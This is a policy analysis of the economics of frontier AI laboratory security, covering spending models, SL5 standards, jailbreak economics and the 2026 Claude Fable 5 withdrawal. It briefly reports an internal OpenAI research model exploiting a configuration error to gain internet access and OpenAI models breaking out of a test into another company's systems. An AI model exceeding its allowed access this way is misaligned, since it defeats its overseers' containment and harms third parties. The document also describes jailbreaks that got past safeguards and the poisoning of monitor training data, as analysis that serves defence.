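Even if more spending would help, a laboratory may have no reason to pay for it. Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb set out the standard economic account of this choice in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002). A firm chooses its security spending, z, to maximise

(v − S(z,v))L − z

where v is the chance of a breach if the firm spends nothing, S(z,v) is the chance after it spends z, and L is the loss from a breach. The first part of the formula is the expected loss that spending prevents, and the second is what the spending costs. Gordon and Loeb assume that every extra dollar lowers the chance of a breach, but by less than the dollar before. The firm should therefore keep spending until the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss.

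Take an invented laboratory with a 30 per cent chance of losing its weights if it spends nothing, and let S = v/(az + 1), with a = 0.01 per million dollars. The first $100 million then halves the chance to 15 per cent, and halving it again takes another $200 million. The best level of spending satisfies

vaL/(az + 1)² = 1, so z = (√(vaL) − 1)/a

If a theft would cost the laboratory $5 billion, then vaL = 0.3 × 0.01 × 5,000 = 15. The square root of 15 is about 3.87, so the best amount to spend is (3.87 − 1)/0.01, or $287 million. That leaves a 7.7 per cent chance of theft.

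Now suppose that the theft would also do $45 billion of harm to other people, through cyberattacks for example. The total loss is then $50 billion, vaL is 150, and the best spending rises to about $1.12 billion, which leaves a 2.4 per cent chance of theft. The extra $837 million would prevent about $2.65 billion of expected harm, so society should want the laboratory to spend it. But only a tenth of that harm, about $265 million, would fall on the laboratory, which is less than the extra spending. A manager who answers to shareholders would therefore be correct to stop at $287 million.

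The gap can be much wider when the attacker is hard to stop. Suppose the attacker is a leading state, and the first $2 billion of spending halves the chance of theft (a = 0.0005). Spending $100 million would reduce the laboratory's own expected loss by only about $71 million, so by this formula the laboratory should spend nothing against that attacker.

| Attacker | Loss counted | Best spending | Chance of theft that remains |
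|---|---|---|---|
| First $100 million halves the chance | Laboratory's own, $5 billion | $287 million | 7.7% |
| First $100 million halves the chance | Everyone's, $50 billion | $1.12 billion | 2.4% |
| First $2 billion halves the chance | Laboratory's own, $5 billion | Nothing | 30% |
| First $2 billion halves the chance | Everyone's, $50 billion | $3.48 billion | 11% |

This matches Ladish's view that existing incentives might get real companies to SL3, and some of them to SL4, but not to SL5.

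Gordon and Loeb's best-known result is that, for the two families of breach function they studied, a firm should never spend more than 1/e of its expected loss on security, or about 37 per cent (e is about 2.718). In the first example, the expected loss is 30 per cent of $5 billion, or $1.5 billion, so the limit is about $552 million, and the best level of spending is well below that. In 2015, Gordon, Loeb and two colleagues extended the result to harm done to others, and found that counting this harm should raise spending by at most 37 per cent of the harm's expected value.

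Gordon and Loeb's limit does not hold for every defence. Jan Willemson showed in 2006 that a breach function can meet their assumptions and still justify spending half of the expected loss. Relaxing those assumptions slightly can bring the share close to 100 per cent. Kjell Hausken found in the same year that other plausible breach functions also justify spending above the limit, including one where early spending achieves little and later spending achieves a lot. In 2012 Yuliy Baryshnikov proved that the limit holds as long as no dollar removes a larger fraction of the remaining risk than the dollar before it.

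The limit fails if, for example, a secure facility costs $1.4 billion and each dollar spent on it removes an equal share of the 30 per cent risk until none is left. The expected loss is $1.5 billion, so each dollar prevents about $1.07 of it, and the laboratory should pay for the whole facility even though that costs 93 per cent of the expected loss. The strongest security measures may be even further from what Gordon and Loeb assumed, because one remaining gap can undo the rest, so most of the benefit may come with the last part of the spending. A finance director should not treat 37 per cent as a ceiling for work of this kind.

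The formula also assumes that attackers don't respond to what the defender spends. Nobody knows the values of v, a and L for any laboratory. The formula can show why a well-run company would spend less than society wants, but not how large the shortfall is.

### Whether self-interest is enough

The natural objection is that laboratories don't need to be told to protect the weights, because they already have a strong commercial reason to protect their most valuable asset.

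The objection is right that the private loss could be large. The $5 billion in the example is only 0.5 per cent of the value of a $1 trillion company, which Anthropic reportedly was in late 2026. If a theft would reduce that value by 5 per cent, shareholders would lose $50 billion, and the company would choose to spend $1.12 billion out of self-interest alone.

But unlike a robbed bank, a laboratory that loses a copy of its weights still has the original. It can go on serving its customers, few of whom would buy from a thief, and within months it will probably have replaced the stolen model with a better one. The harm to other people can last much longer. Shareholders are also not liable for more than they invested. Anthropic's policy covers weapons that could do as much damage as COVID-19, which cost the world economy trillions of dollars. No laboratory could pay for that, so its owners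 have no financial reason to prepare for damage beyond the company's value. The problem is worse at a small laboratory with an equally dangerous model, since it has less to lose.

The objection shows that laboratories will buy a good deal of security without outside pressure, which critics such as Ladish accept, but not that they will buy enough. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues ask organisations to weigh a technique's value and its potential for misuse against the cost of protecting it. The market rewards a company for guarding what is valuable to it, but much less for preventing misuse that harms others.

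Laboratories probably have even less private incentive to invest in safeguards against misuse than in preventing theft, although the critics write mainly about theft. When someone misuses a deployed model, the laboratory loses no asset. Other people suffer nearly all the direct harm, and the laboratory suffers only through lawsuits, regulation and damage to its reputation. Strict filters also annoy paying customers by blocking harmless questions.

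### How racing changes the sum

Competition makes it harder for a laboratory to adopt security measures that slow its research. Aschenbrenner called this a tragedy of the commons, because a measure that slows research by 10 per cent may hurt a laboratory that adopts it alone, even if the country would benefit from every laboratory adopting it. He argued that it is better to keep an advantage while moving at 90 per cent of full speed than to lose the whole advantage to theft.

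The Gordon-Loeb formula can include this cost. Suppose that every dollar spent on security also loses the laboratory two dollars' worth of ground to competitors. Each security dollar then has to prevent three dollars of loss to be worth spending, and the best spending in the first example falls from $287 million to $124 million, which leaves a 13 per cent chance of theft. The two-dollar figure may be too low. If a third of Anthropic's compute went to research, slowing that research by 10 per cent would waste compute worth about $1.3 billion a year at the third-quarter pace, more than four times the $287 million.

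If all the laboratories agreed to the same slowdown, none would lose ground to the others, and each would return to spending $287 million on security. That would still be far below the $1.12 billion that would be best for society, because the laboratories would not be counting harm to outsiders.

Racing could also lead laboratories to spend more on defence. A laboratory that is slightly ahead suffers a larger private loss if a close competitor steals its model, so it should spend more to prevent theft. This incentive is strongest for defending against commercial rivals, and weaker for defending against a foreign intelligence service that wants the model for its own government and will never sell it to the laboratory's customers.

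A laboratory's security also protects the public less when a competitor is careless. Suppose two laboratories have equally dangerous models, and one has a 30 per cent chance of losing its model to theft. If the other raises its security spending from $287 million to $1.12 billion, the chance that somebody steals at least one model falls only from 35 to 32 per cent. If both spend the larger amount, that chance falls below 5 per cent.

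Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) cites this "collective action problem" as the reason it separates the company's own plans from its recommendations to the industry. In the policies that Stelling and colleagues reviewed, OpenAI and Anthropic had already reserved the right to lower their safeguards if a competitor released a similarly dangerous model without equivalent protection.

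Such clauses make sense for each company, but they make it easier for all of them to weaken their commitments together. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), complains that the new policy leaves almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models, and that its security roadmap consists of public goals that the company may change. Anthropic postponed one of those goals in May, though it announced the change and explained why.

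A binding agreement would reduce both the amount of security laboratories need and its cost. Anthropic notes in its policy that developers under a credible safety regime would not have to protect their model weights from one another, so each could concentrate on attackers outside the agreement. But a laboratory would have to trust that its competitors were paying for the measures they had promised, and at present it has little evidence beyond their published policies.

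## The case that staff, time and state help are scarcer than money

The case for spending more depends on laboratories being able to turn money into protection. Some people who work on laboratory security doubt that they can, at least quickly. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed its prospectus, enough to fund any security project. But few people can do the most demanding work, much of it takes years, and governments control some of the help that laboratories need.

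### Skilled staff

Defending against an intelligence agency takes people who know how one works, and few of them are outside government. The SL5 Task Force, which is drafting a standard for RAND's highest security level, draws on this group. In May 2025 Thiergart, who co-leads the task force, said it had around 40 members. By March 2026 the technical side alone had 100, according to Thiergart and colleagues. That growth did not add many specialists to the field. Some of the 100 are security engineers at frontier laboratories, and working on the standard may leave them less time to defend their employers.

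Thiergart estimates, informally, that a very high proportion of the laboratories' technical staff are not American citizens, including some who are irreplaceable. If only citizens with security clearances could work with the weights, a laboratory would lose researchers it could not replace at any salary. Thiergart also thinks it would be extremely hard to get the best engineers to move to the desert and work beside a data centre.

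Hiring also creates risks. RAND's SL5 benchmark strongly limits outside software, so a laboratory might hire hundreds of engineers to write its own versions. New internal tools have had few users to find their flaws, and each new engineer is a possible insider threat. If each person with access has a 0.1 per cent chance per year of turning against the company, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 10 per cent with 100 people and 26 per cent with 300. If every sensitive action needs two people, an attack requires at least two bad insiders, who would also have to find each other. The chance that at least two of 300 people turn in the same year is under 4 per cent.

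Public bodies look for similar people. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute's job board listed eight openings, one in its red team. At least four of the eight were invitations to express interest. An employer that keeps such invitations open would probably make room for a good candidate, which suggests that candidates are scarcer than posts. This is weak evidence, since an institute that had already filled most of its jobs could post the same list.

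### Calendar time

Anthropic delayed training a new base model by more than a month to strengthen its protection against weight theft first. (A base model is the product of the first stage of training, before the developer teaches it to behave as an assistant.) The company disclosed the delay in its prospectus, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). In the prospectus, Anthropic also warns investors that safety measures may slow its progress relative to competitors and affect its revenue growth.

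Delaying a model's release by a month for security work can cost more than the work itself. If a new model raised Anthropic's revenue by 10 per cent, releasing it a month late would cost the company about $565 million in sales, at its sales rate in the third quarter of 2026. That is almost twice what the hypothetical laboratory in the first Gordon-Loeb example would spend on security.

The delay suggests that even a company as rich as Anthropic could not get these safeguards ready on its own schedule. It also counts against the claim that competition always pushes security aside, because Anthropic waited for them. But the company has not publicly explained why the safeguards were late, and it might have avoided the delay by starting sooner or putting more people on the work.

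OpenAI lost time in 2026 when it halted training and evaluation of its most capable models. It did so after an internal research model briefly exploited a configuration error on 2 September to get limited internet access, according to the Reuters report *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, carried by KSL. OpenAI resumed on 1 October with extra safeguards and no internet access for frontier training. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) puts the suspension at 11 days, which would mean it began around 20 September, more than two weeks after the incident.

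### What SL5 would require

Time is shortest at SL5, the security level meant to withstand top-priority operations by leading states. Thiergart and colleagues wrote a draft standard for SL5 with help from security staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies. Under it, a laboratory would disconnect its research network from the internet and all other outside networks. Within that network it would build weight enclaves, smaller zones for the machines with direct access to the protected models. It would train, fine-tune and run those models inside an enclave, on machines that run only code the laboratory has tested and signed. Each enclave would have to be in a single facility. The laboratory would also cap how fast data can leave, and would move anything too large for the connection on encrypted drives.

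These rules could prevent a laboratory from training one model across several sites, because the sites have to keep exchanging the updates that each one calculates. A full exchange of 2 terabytes, for example, would take 23 days over a connection limited to 1 megabyte a second. Couriers carrying drives would be much faster. Thiergart and colleagues suggest daily deliveries as a speculative option for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. But sites that would otherwise exchange updates every ten seconds would then exchange them once a day. The laboratory could instead train the model at a single site, if it found one with enough electricity.

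An isolated enclave can't serve customers over the internet either. The draft mainly concerns models that a laboratory uses internally to automate AI research, and Thiergart and colleagues expect that use to become worth more than selling access. In the 2025 talk, Thiergart said it was an open question whether a laboratory could keep running models at SL5 at all.

Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that protect the weights even if an attacker controls the computer around them or has physical possession of the hardware, but such chips are not ready. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the host computer's processor for part of this protection, and commercial security designs do not cover physical attacks. Current chips also cannot stop an attacker from combining several permitted operations to leak the weights. A laboratory could prevent this by allowing only larger blocks of code that it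 has checked as a whole, but its software would become more complicated.

Even an isolated laboratory has to bring in data, some of which may contain hidden attacks. An attacker who cannot get the weights out might still corrupt the data used to train a monitoring model, so that the model overlooks certain behaviour. Under the draft, the laboratory would hold incoming data in a separate area until automated checks and a human reviewer clear it. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available checks are insufficient against sophisticated attackers. Money can fund research into better checks, but no one can say when that research will succeed.

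The Task Force wants laboratories to finish the slow parts in advance, so that they could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. No laboratory could reach SL5 next year, whatever its budget, because it would need chips that no one makes yet.

### Slower research

Strict security would slow both safety and capability research, and some safety researchers expect it to slow safety research more. No one has a general theory of how to make an advanced model safe, so much of the work is trying things on the most capable model available, such as training it in a new way or looking for gaps in the system that monitors it. This work goes best when many people have wide access to the newest model, but a security team has to prevent such access.

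If an experiment takes one day and its approval takes two, a researcher who needs each result before designing the next experiment would complete 30 in 90 days instead of 90. Interpretability research produces large amounts of data about the model's internals, and a security team may not let that data leave the enclave in case it reveals the weights. Researchers would also have fewer colleagues to discuss results with. Thiergart thinks the extreme separation typical of secret American programmes would reduce laboratories' productivity too much.

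Safety depends on how much safety work researchers can finish before a more dangerous model arrives. If security slows safety and capability research by the same fraction, that amount stays the same. If it slows capability research by 20 per cent and safety research by 30 per cent, the next model would take 1.25 times as long to arrive, but safety researchers would finish only 87.5 per cent (0.7 × 1.25) of the work they would otherwise have done by then.

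The percentages are invented, and no laboratory appears to have published real ones, though Anthropic's prototypes of isolated systems might eventually provide them. The difference between the two slowdowns may well be small, because capability researchers need the newest model too, and safety researchers can do some of their work on weaker models outside the enclave. Safety researchers could also submit ten experiments for approval at once. Weak security can also harm safety research, because a competitor that steals a model may force everyone to move faster.

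### Repairing flaws

Small groups of volunteers maintain some of the outside software that laboratories run. AI tools now find flaws in such software much faster than maintainers fix them. In the May 2025 talk, Thiergart described an early case in which someone used OpenAI's o3 model to find a previously unknown flaw in the core of the Linux operating system.

If AI tools report 500 flaws a month in some set of programs and the maintainers fix 100, the backlog grows by 400 a month. If a company pays to double the rate of discovery, the backlog grows by 900 a month, and each unfixed report could leak to an attacker. But if only 5 per cent of the 500 reports are serious, the maintainers could fix all 25 serious flaws each month, provided that someone picked them out. So a grant for sorting and repair would do more good than another search.

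Some of the organisations that need this work do lack money. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, proposes a coalition of companies to provide funds, tools and expertise for open-source software and for fragile systems such as those of water utilities. It also recommends that Congress pay nonprofits for diagnosis and patching. OpenAI's *Daybreak* offers $1 billion in credits for defenders. The credits pay for a model's work but not for the time maintainers spend checking each patch, and they also bring OpenAI customers.

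According to TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders*, hospitals, school districts and water utilities often lack the capacity to run advanced security models themselves, so OpenAI plans to reach them through outside security firms.

A laboratory is better able than a water utility to repair its own copy of a program without waiting for the maintainer, or to stop using the program. The shortage of repair capacity therefore limits a laboratory less than it limits the suppliers and customers through which an attacker might reach it.

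### How experts ranked the priorities

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked people in the field what it should do first. They interviewed more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and civil society, then refined the answers in a workshop. Participants ranked areas of work both by importance and by cost-effectiveness. These are the top six on each list:

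| Rank | Most important | Most cost-effective |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI | A public collection of trusted security tools and guidance |
| 2 | Sharing of threat intelligence and incident reports | Specifications for top-level red-teaming |
| 3 | Permission rules for AI agents | Plans for responding to incidents |
| 4 | Hardware that protects weights and data while in use | Risk management for AI agents |
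| 5 | AI that writes more secure code | Threat models for AI systems that attack their own infrastructure |
| 6 | Joint investment by government and laboratories | Sharing of threat intelligence and incident reports |

Only two of the six most cost-effective areas are also among the ten most important: sharing intelligence and incident reports, and risk management for AI agents, which ranks tenth in importance. The cost-effective areas are mostly documents and arrangements between organisations, which take expert time but little equipment. The most important areas include a deterrence strategy that only a government can adopt and hardware that takes years to develop.

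This pattern fits the view that money is not the main obstacle, but doesn't test that view. A ranking by cost-effectiveness favours cheap work, and neither list compares a larger budget with more staff or more time. Gekker and colleagues also call for public investment in measures that companies cannot justify commercially. In those cases, as critics complain, the laboratory may have the money but lack a business reason to spend it.

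The exact order of the proposals deserves little weight. If 20 people score a proposal out of ten and their scores typically vary by two points, the average is uncertain by nearly half a point, which could be enough to reverse the order of neighbouring proposals.

Some of the authors would profit from the recommendations. Gekker, Lahav and Omer Nevo work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming, security assessments and audits to frontier laboratories and governments. Lahav and Nevo co-founded the company and hold equity in it. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop. Specifications for top-level red-teaming, which ranked second for cost-effectiveness, could expand the market for Irregular's services. Another author, Smith, co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring AI agents.

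Gekker and colleagues disclose all this. RAND had independent reviewers read the disclosure first and then look for signs that the method or the recommendations favoured the authors' businesses. This review makes crude bias less likely, but it can't correct for the choice of interviewees. People who work on AI security probably rate its problems as more urgent than other experts would.

### What governments could supply

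OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework*, from June 2026, argues that the US government has capabilities no company can replicate, including classified intelligence and secure computing environments. Sharing intelligence is probably the cheapest form of state help. A laboratory that learns which supplier a foreign agency has broken into can replace that supplier instead of having to suspect all of them. In August 2026 more than a hundred organisations, including Anthropic and Google, signed OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, which asks governments to share threat intelligence and to fund defenders who lack staff or budget.

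Agencies can share classified intelligence only with people they have cleared. Thiergart considers the American clearance process too slow for the industry, so the SL5 draft proposes a private system with five levels. At the lowest, staff go through basic checks and sign an ordinary confidentiality agreement. The top two involve interviews with the employee and referees. Only people at the highest level could enter the most sensitive areas without an escort, and they would have to go in pairs. Thiergart and colleagues regard this as the closest a private employer could come to a government clearance, but they don't know whether it would be enough against a state. Laboratories might need classified contracts or new legal powers.

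Joint funding is for measures that protect the public more than the company. Thiergart suggests incentives other than cash, such as cheaper electricity or exemptions from building rules for companies that reach a given security level. A cash subsidy would be expensive. In the first Gordon-Loeb example, the laboratory stops spending at $287 million, but the best amount for society is $1.12 billion. The last dollar of that larger amount prevents a dollar of loss, and only ten cents of that loss would fall on the laboratory, so the government would have to pay 90 cents of each extra dollar, or about $754 million in total. If the law required the extra spending instead, the laboratory would pay the full $837 million. This would prevent $265 million of its own expected losses, so it would be $572 million worse off, and taxpayers would pay only for enforcement.

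A requirement on every laboratory would also ease the fear of falling behind a less careful competitor. Bengio and colleagues found that most risk management is still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions are starting to write some practices into law. OpenAI published *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* in October 2026, after its models had broken out of a test and into another company's systems. The paper asks governments to require model developers, the services that host models, the businesses that deploy them and their users to secure the systems they control. It also asks governments to encourage investment in cybersecurity and strengthen public institutions, and it names underfunded maintenance as a decades-old problem.

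OpenAI has its own reasons to ask for this. Rules for the whole industry would bind its competitors, and duties on deployers and users would spread responsibility. The proposal also calls for giving defenders advanced AI, and OpenAI sells AI tools for defence. The proposal could still be right, but governments should look closely at how much of the burden it would leave with developers.

Enforcement also needs skilled staff. In June 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank whose chief executive co-leads the SL5 Task Force, commented on an earlier framework with the same main title as OpenAI's. The earlier framework's central rule is that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's testing body, evaluates models before release. The centre could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline, so the rule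 would be effective only if the centre had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier model. The institute also suggests that with roughly five frontier laboratories, government assessors could be faster and more independent than a new private industry. Relying on government assessors would leave less business for firms like Irregular.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) proposes that federal agencies publish hazard levels for AI within six months, each with its own required safeguards, as the government already does for nuclear facilities. Independent examiners would work inside the companies. Officials might be able to write the scale in six months, but they would also have to find the examiners. If they required SL5 at a hazard level that a model had already reached, the law would amount to a ban until the necessary hardware existed.

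### Which shortages money could relieve

A laboratory can pay more for staff. A hundred specialists at $2 million a year each would cost $50 million a quarter, or 0.5 per cent of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure bill in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's security team has grown rapidly, which suggests that a company can find recruits if it wants them. But if five laboratories bid for the same 200 people, salaries rise without adding to the number of specialists in the industry. That number grows only when higher pay attracts people from banks, defence contractors and intelligence agencies, or when laboratories train beginners, who need years to gain experience of state attackers. Recruiting from intelligence agencies also weakens the institutions whose help the laboratories want.

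Computing power can replace some of this labour. In November 2026 OpenAI announced a security sprint in which its staff and researchers from an outside firm, Cathedral, would use its models to look for weaknesses in its systems. It was also raising the rewards it pays outsiders who report flaws, according to Hale (2026), in *Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient*. Models could also check code for an enclave in minutes, which would shorten the approval delays that researchers fear. But a model can't reliably judge whether an employee is loyal, and it may itself be a threat to the laboratory. And if models find hundreds of flaws in a week, the company's engineers face the same kind of backlog as the volunteers who maintain open-source software.

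Earlier planning can save years, though a laboratory may have no private reason to pay for it. Suppose an isolated site costs $1.5 billion and takes three years to build, and the laboratory sees an even chance that it will need one. Waiting until it is sure saves $750 million on average, but if it does need the site, it must go without one for three years. If having the site during those years would cut the chance of a theft that does $50 billion of harm by 10 percentage points, starting early prevents an average of 0.5 × 0.1 × $50 billion, or $2.5 billion, of harm. That is well worth $750 million to society, but if only a tenth of the harm would fall on the laboratory, its own benefit is $250 million, and it will wait. A few years later it may correctly say that it has run out of time, although a decision about money caused the shortage.

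The Task Force's plan to do only the slow parts early makes this decision easier. If those parts cost $300 million, the laboratory would waste $150 million on average. But it could then finish the site in six months instead of three years, which keeps five sixths of the benefit, or about $208 million for the laboratory itself. On these numbers, it should start now even if it considers only its own losses. It would still depend on chipmakers for hardware and on the government for intelligence and clearances.

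## The case that attackers can offset extra spending

Even a laboratory with plenty of staff, time and government help may gain little security from them if attackers adapt to its defences. Attackers can study a new defence until they find a way around it. They can also move to a model with weaker protection, or download one that its developer no longer controls. The Gordon-Loeb formula leaves out these responses.

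### Attackers need only one gap

Suppose a model has 200 weak points, any one of which is enough for an attacker, and its developer has a 95 per cent chance of closing each. About ten will stay open. If the developer works much harder and raises the chance to 99 per cent, about two will stay open, and the chance of closing all 200 is still only 13 per cent.

A model's defenses will probably always have some gaps, because it learns from examples which requests to refuse, and no set of examples can cover every possible request. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, concludes that all models are vulnerable in principle. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

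Attackers also learn from each new defence. According to CNAS, developers had made real progress against jailbreaks by January 2026, but stronger attacks soon made jailbreaks easier to find again. An expert may need weeks to find one, but other people can then copy it with almost no effort. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cites reports that the militant group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking. Each improvement in defence also has drawbacks for developers, including that stricter filters block some harmless requests.

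But a defence that some attackers can beat may still stop most of them. In the example, an attacker who tries weak points in random order needs about 18 tries on average to find one of ten gaps, and 67 to find one of two. The developer has made the attack almost four times as much work, though the model is still not secure. RAND assumes a professional hacker can spend up to $10,000 on an operation, so that hacker could not afford a jailbreak that costs $20,000 to find, but a crime syndicate could.

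*System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian, 2004) shows that an attacker gives up if its cost of effort, relative to what it would gain, is higher than the defender's. The defender then only has to do enough to keep the attacker away. If the attacker's ratio is lower, the defender has to do everything it can, and the attacker keeps attacking.

A common formula for contests illustrates this by setting the chance of a successful attack equal to the attacker's share of the two sides' total spending. The table assumes that the laboratory spends first and that each attacker then spends the amount that maximizes its expected net gain.

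| Laboratory spends | Criminals who would gain $10 million | State that would gain $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | Spend $2.2 million, 68% chance of success | Spends $31 million, 97% chance |
| $10 million | Give up | Spends $90 million, 90% chance |
| $100 million | Give up | Spends $216 million, 68% chance |
| $250 million | Give up | Spends $250 million, 50% chance |
| $1 billion | Give up | Gives up |

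When the laboratory raises its spending on defences from $100 million to $250 million, the state responds by spending another $34 million. The state's chance of success falls to 50 per cent, rather than the 46 per cent it would have reached without the extra money, so its response cancels only a small part of the benefit.

This result depends on the formula. Varian assumed that only the difference between the attacker's and defender's efforts matters, so an attacker who can afford to match every extra dollar can leave the system no safer than before. The claim that extra spending is futile against a leading state requires something close to this assumption. Against criminals with little to gain, extra spending works under either formula.

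Copying a jailbreak also has a drawback for attackers, because the more people use it, the sooner the developer is likely to notice. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. Anthropic keeps data from customers' use of its Fable 5 model for 30 days to study and stop jailbreaks, although its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that this has real downsides with customers.

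Some laboratories make it hard to warn them about jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that, as of August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with a concrete route for reporting them. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI a universal jailbreak, a reusable one that works on most harmful requests in a domain. The email included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, but Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply. Paying someone to read such emails would cost very little compared with developing new safeguards.

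### Attackers can switch to a weaker model

A laboratory that makes its own model very hard to misuse may divert attackers to a competitor. How much the public gains then depends on how the laboratories' efforts combine. Varian distinguished cases in which safety depends on total effort, on the effort of whoever does least (the weakest link), or on the effort of whoever does most (the best shot). A single city wall is an example of the weakest link, because attackers can climb over its lowest point. A series of walls that attackers must all cross is an example of the best shot, because the highest wall matters most.

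Suppose laboratories A and B have equally capable models, but A spends $80 million a year on safeguards and B spends $20 million. The table shows how much spending counts towards public safety in each case.

| What safety depends on | Now | If A adds $40 million | If B adds $40 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | $100 million | $140 million | $140 million |
| Weakest link | $20 million | $20 million | $60 million |
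| Best shot | $80 million | $120 million | $80 million |

AI security contains examples of all three. If both laboratories pay for repairs to the same open-source program, its security depends on their total effort. If A publishes a better filter and B copies it, both get the best protection available. Misuse is closest to the weakest-link case, because someone refused by A's model can ask B's. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, a nonprofit that Gleave leads, predicts that attackers will try several models, so that everyone's security depends heavily on the weakest models available.

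In the weakest-link case, $60 million of A's spending achieves nothing, and Varian's model predicts that A will cut its budget to match B's. The laboratory with the least to gain from safety, relative to its costs, sets the level for everyone. More laboratories make this worse. If each laboratory has a 90 per cent chance of being careful, the chance that all are careful is 81 per cent with two laboratories and 59 per cent with five.

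In practice, laboratories have not all dropped to the lowest level of protection. In July 2026 FAR.AI found more than a hundredfold spread in the cost of jailbreaking four leading models, and Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public collection of safety test results, still showed differences in November. The best-protected laboratories must therefore see some benefit in doing more than the minimum. They may want to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity, or their models may be able to do more harm than their competitors' models.

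Differences in capability limit how much attackers can gain by switching. If only A's model can plan a certain attack, B's weak safeguards don't help the attacker, and A's safeguards are the main obstacle. Switching also takes time, and every refused request gives a company another chance to notice the attacker.

Where the models are equally capable, the remedy is to strengthen the least-protected laboratory. In the table's weakest-link case, protection triples if B spends another $40 million but doesn't change if A does, so A would do more good by giving B the money. Laboratories are unlikely to fund each other, but they can share what they learn. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to exchange data on jailbreaks and fixes, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged an information-sharing agreement among its members. Confidentiality rules hinder this sharing. Researchers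 who report biological or chemical jailbreaks through OpenAI's or Anthropic's reward programmes sign agreements that don't clearly allow them to warn another company with the same weakness.

Varian's analysis suggests how a law could raise the minimum level of security. If one laboratory had to compensate another for every failure, the second would have no reason to spend anything on security, and its neglect would undo the first's work. A standard of due care avoids this problem because a laboratory that meets it owes nothing, while one that falls short pays for the damage. Each then has a reason to comply as long as the other does. Whoever set the standard would also have to account for harm to outsiders. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards is one candidate, but a national law could not easily bind a developer in another country.

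### Published weights are out of the developer's control

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable computers can run the model without filters or monitoring and remove its safety training, as a thief could with stolen weights. *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025) described the guardrails of such models as "illusory and easily removed".

The safeguards may be weak even before anyone removes them. *Security Stress Test*, a FAR.AI study by Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an openly released Chinese model. The model refused every direct harmful request, but attempts to bypass its safeguards succeeded in 98 to 100 per cent of cases in every area tested, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. The tests used DeepSeek's own online service, so they measure the safeguards and not the effect of publishing the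 weights. Because the weights are public, DeepSeek cannot fix the weakness in copies that people have already downloaded.

Once an open model can give some kind of dangerous help, no amount of spending on safeguards by Anthropic or OpenAI can keep that help from a determined attacker. Their safeguards only delay access until such a model is released. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI*, advised readers to assume that other frontier models are at most a few months behind the leader and open models less than a year behind. On that estimate, even perfect safeguards on today's best model would keep its most dangerous abilities from the public for less than a year.

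Defenders can fix many flaws in that time. Suppose a new model can find 1,200 serious flaws in important software, and organisations with early access fix 100 a month. If an equally capable open model appears after three months, attackers can still use 900 of the flaws, compared with 300 if it appears after nine months. Anthropic followed this reasoning in Project Glasswing. It gave Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, first to 12 partners and later to some 40 more American software companies, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools.

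A delay is less useful where defenders need a long time to prepare. Developing a vaccine or stockpiling protective equipment may take longer than an open model takes to catch up, so a delay of a few months may not be enough to protect against biological misuse. Schneier thought a delay could be useful if countries used it to agree on what to do about AI, but he saw no institution able to bring about such an agreement.

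### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 because of a jailbreak, and the argument that followed was largely about whether attackers could have got the same help elsewhere. Anthropic had released the model to the public on 9 June. It is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which only selected organisations could use, but with added safeguards to block dangerous cyber work. In the month before the launch, Anthropic had moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on those safeguards. Its own staff and outside testers, including the US and British governments, had spent thousands of hours trying to get past the safeguards.

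Within days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite the safeguards. In one case it also produced code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then raised the problem on a call with White House officials on 11 June and spoke to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent the same day. At least five other companies contacted senior officials, according to an Axios report summarised in The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown*.

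On 12 June the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. The two sides gave different accounts of the hours before. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that White House adviser David Sacks said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A source familiar with Anthropic said the company had 90 minutes' notice and no earlier warning of a national security threat.

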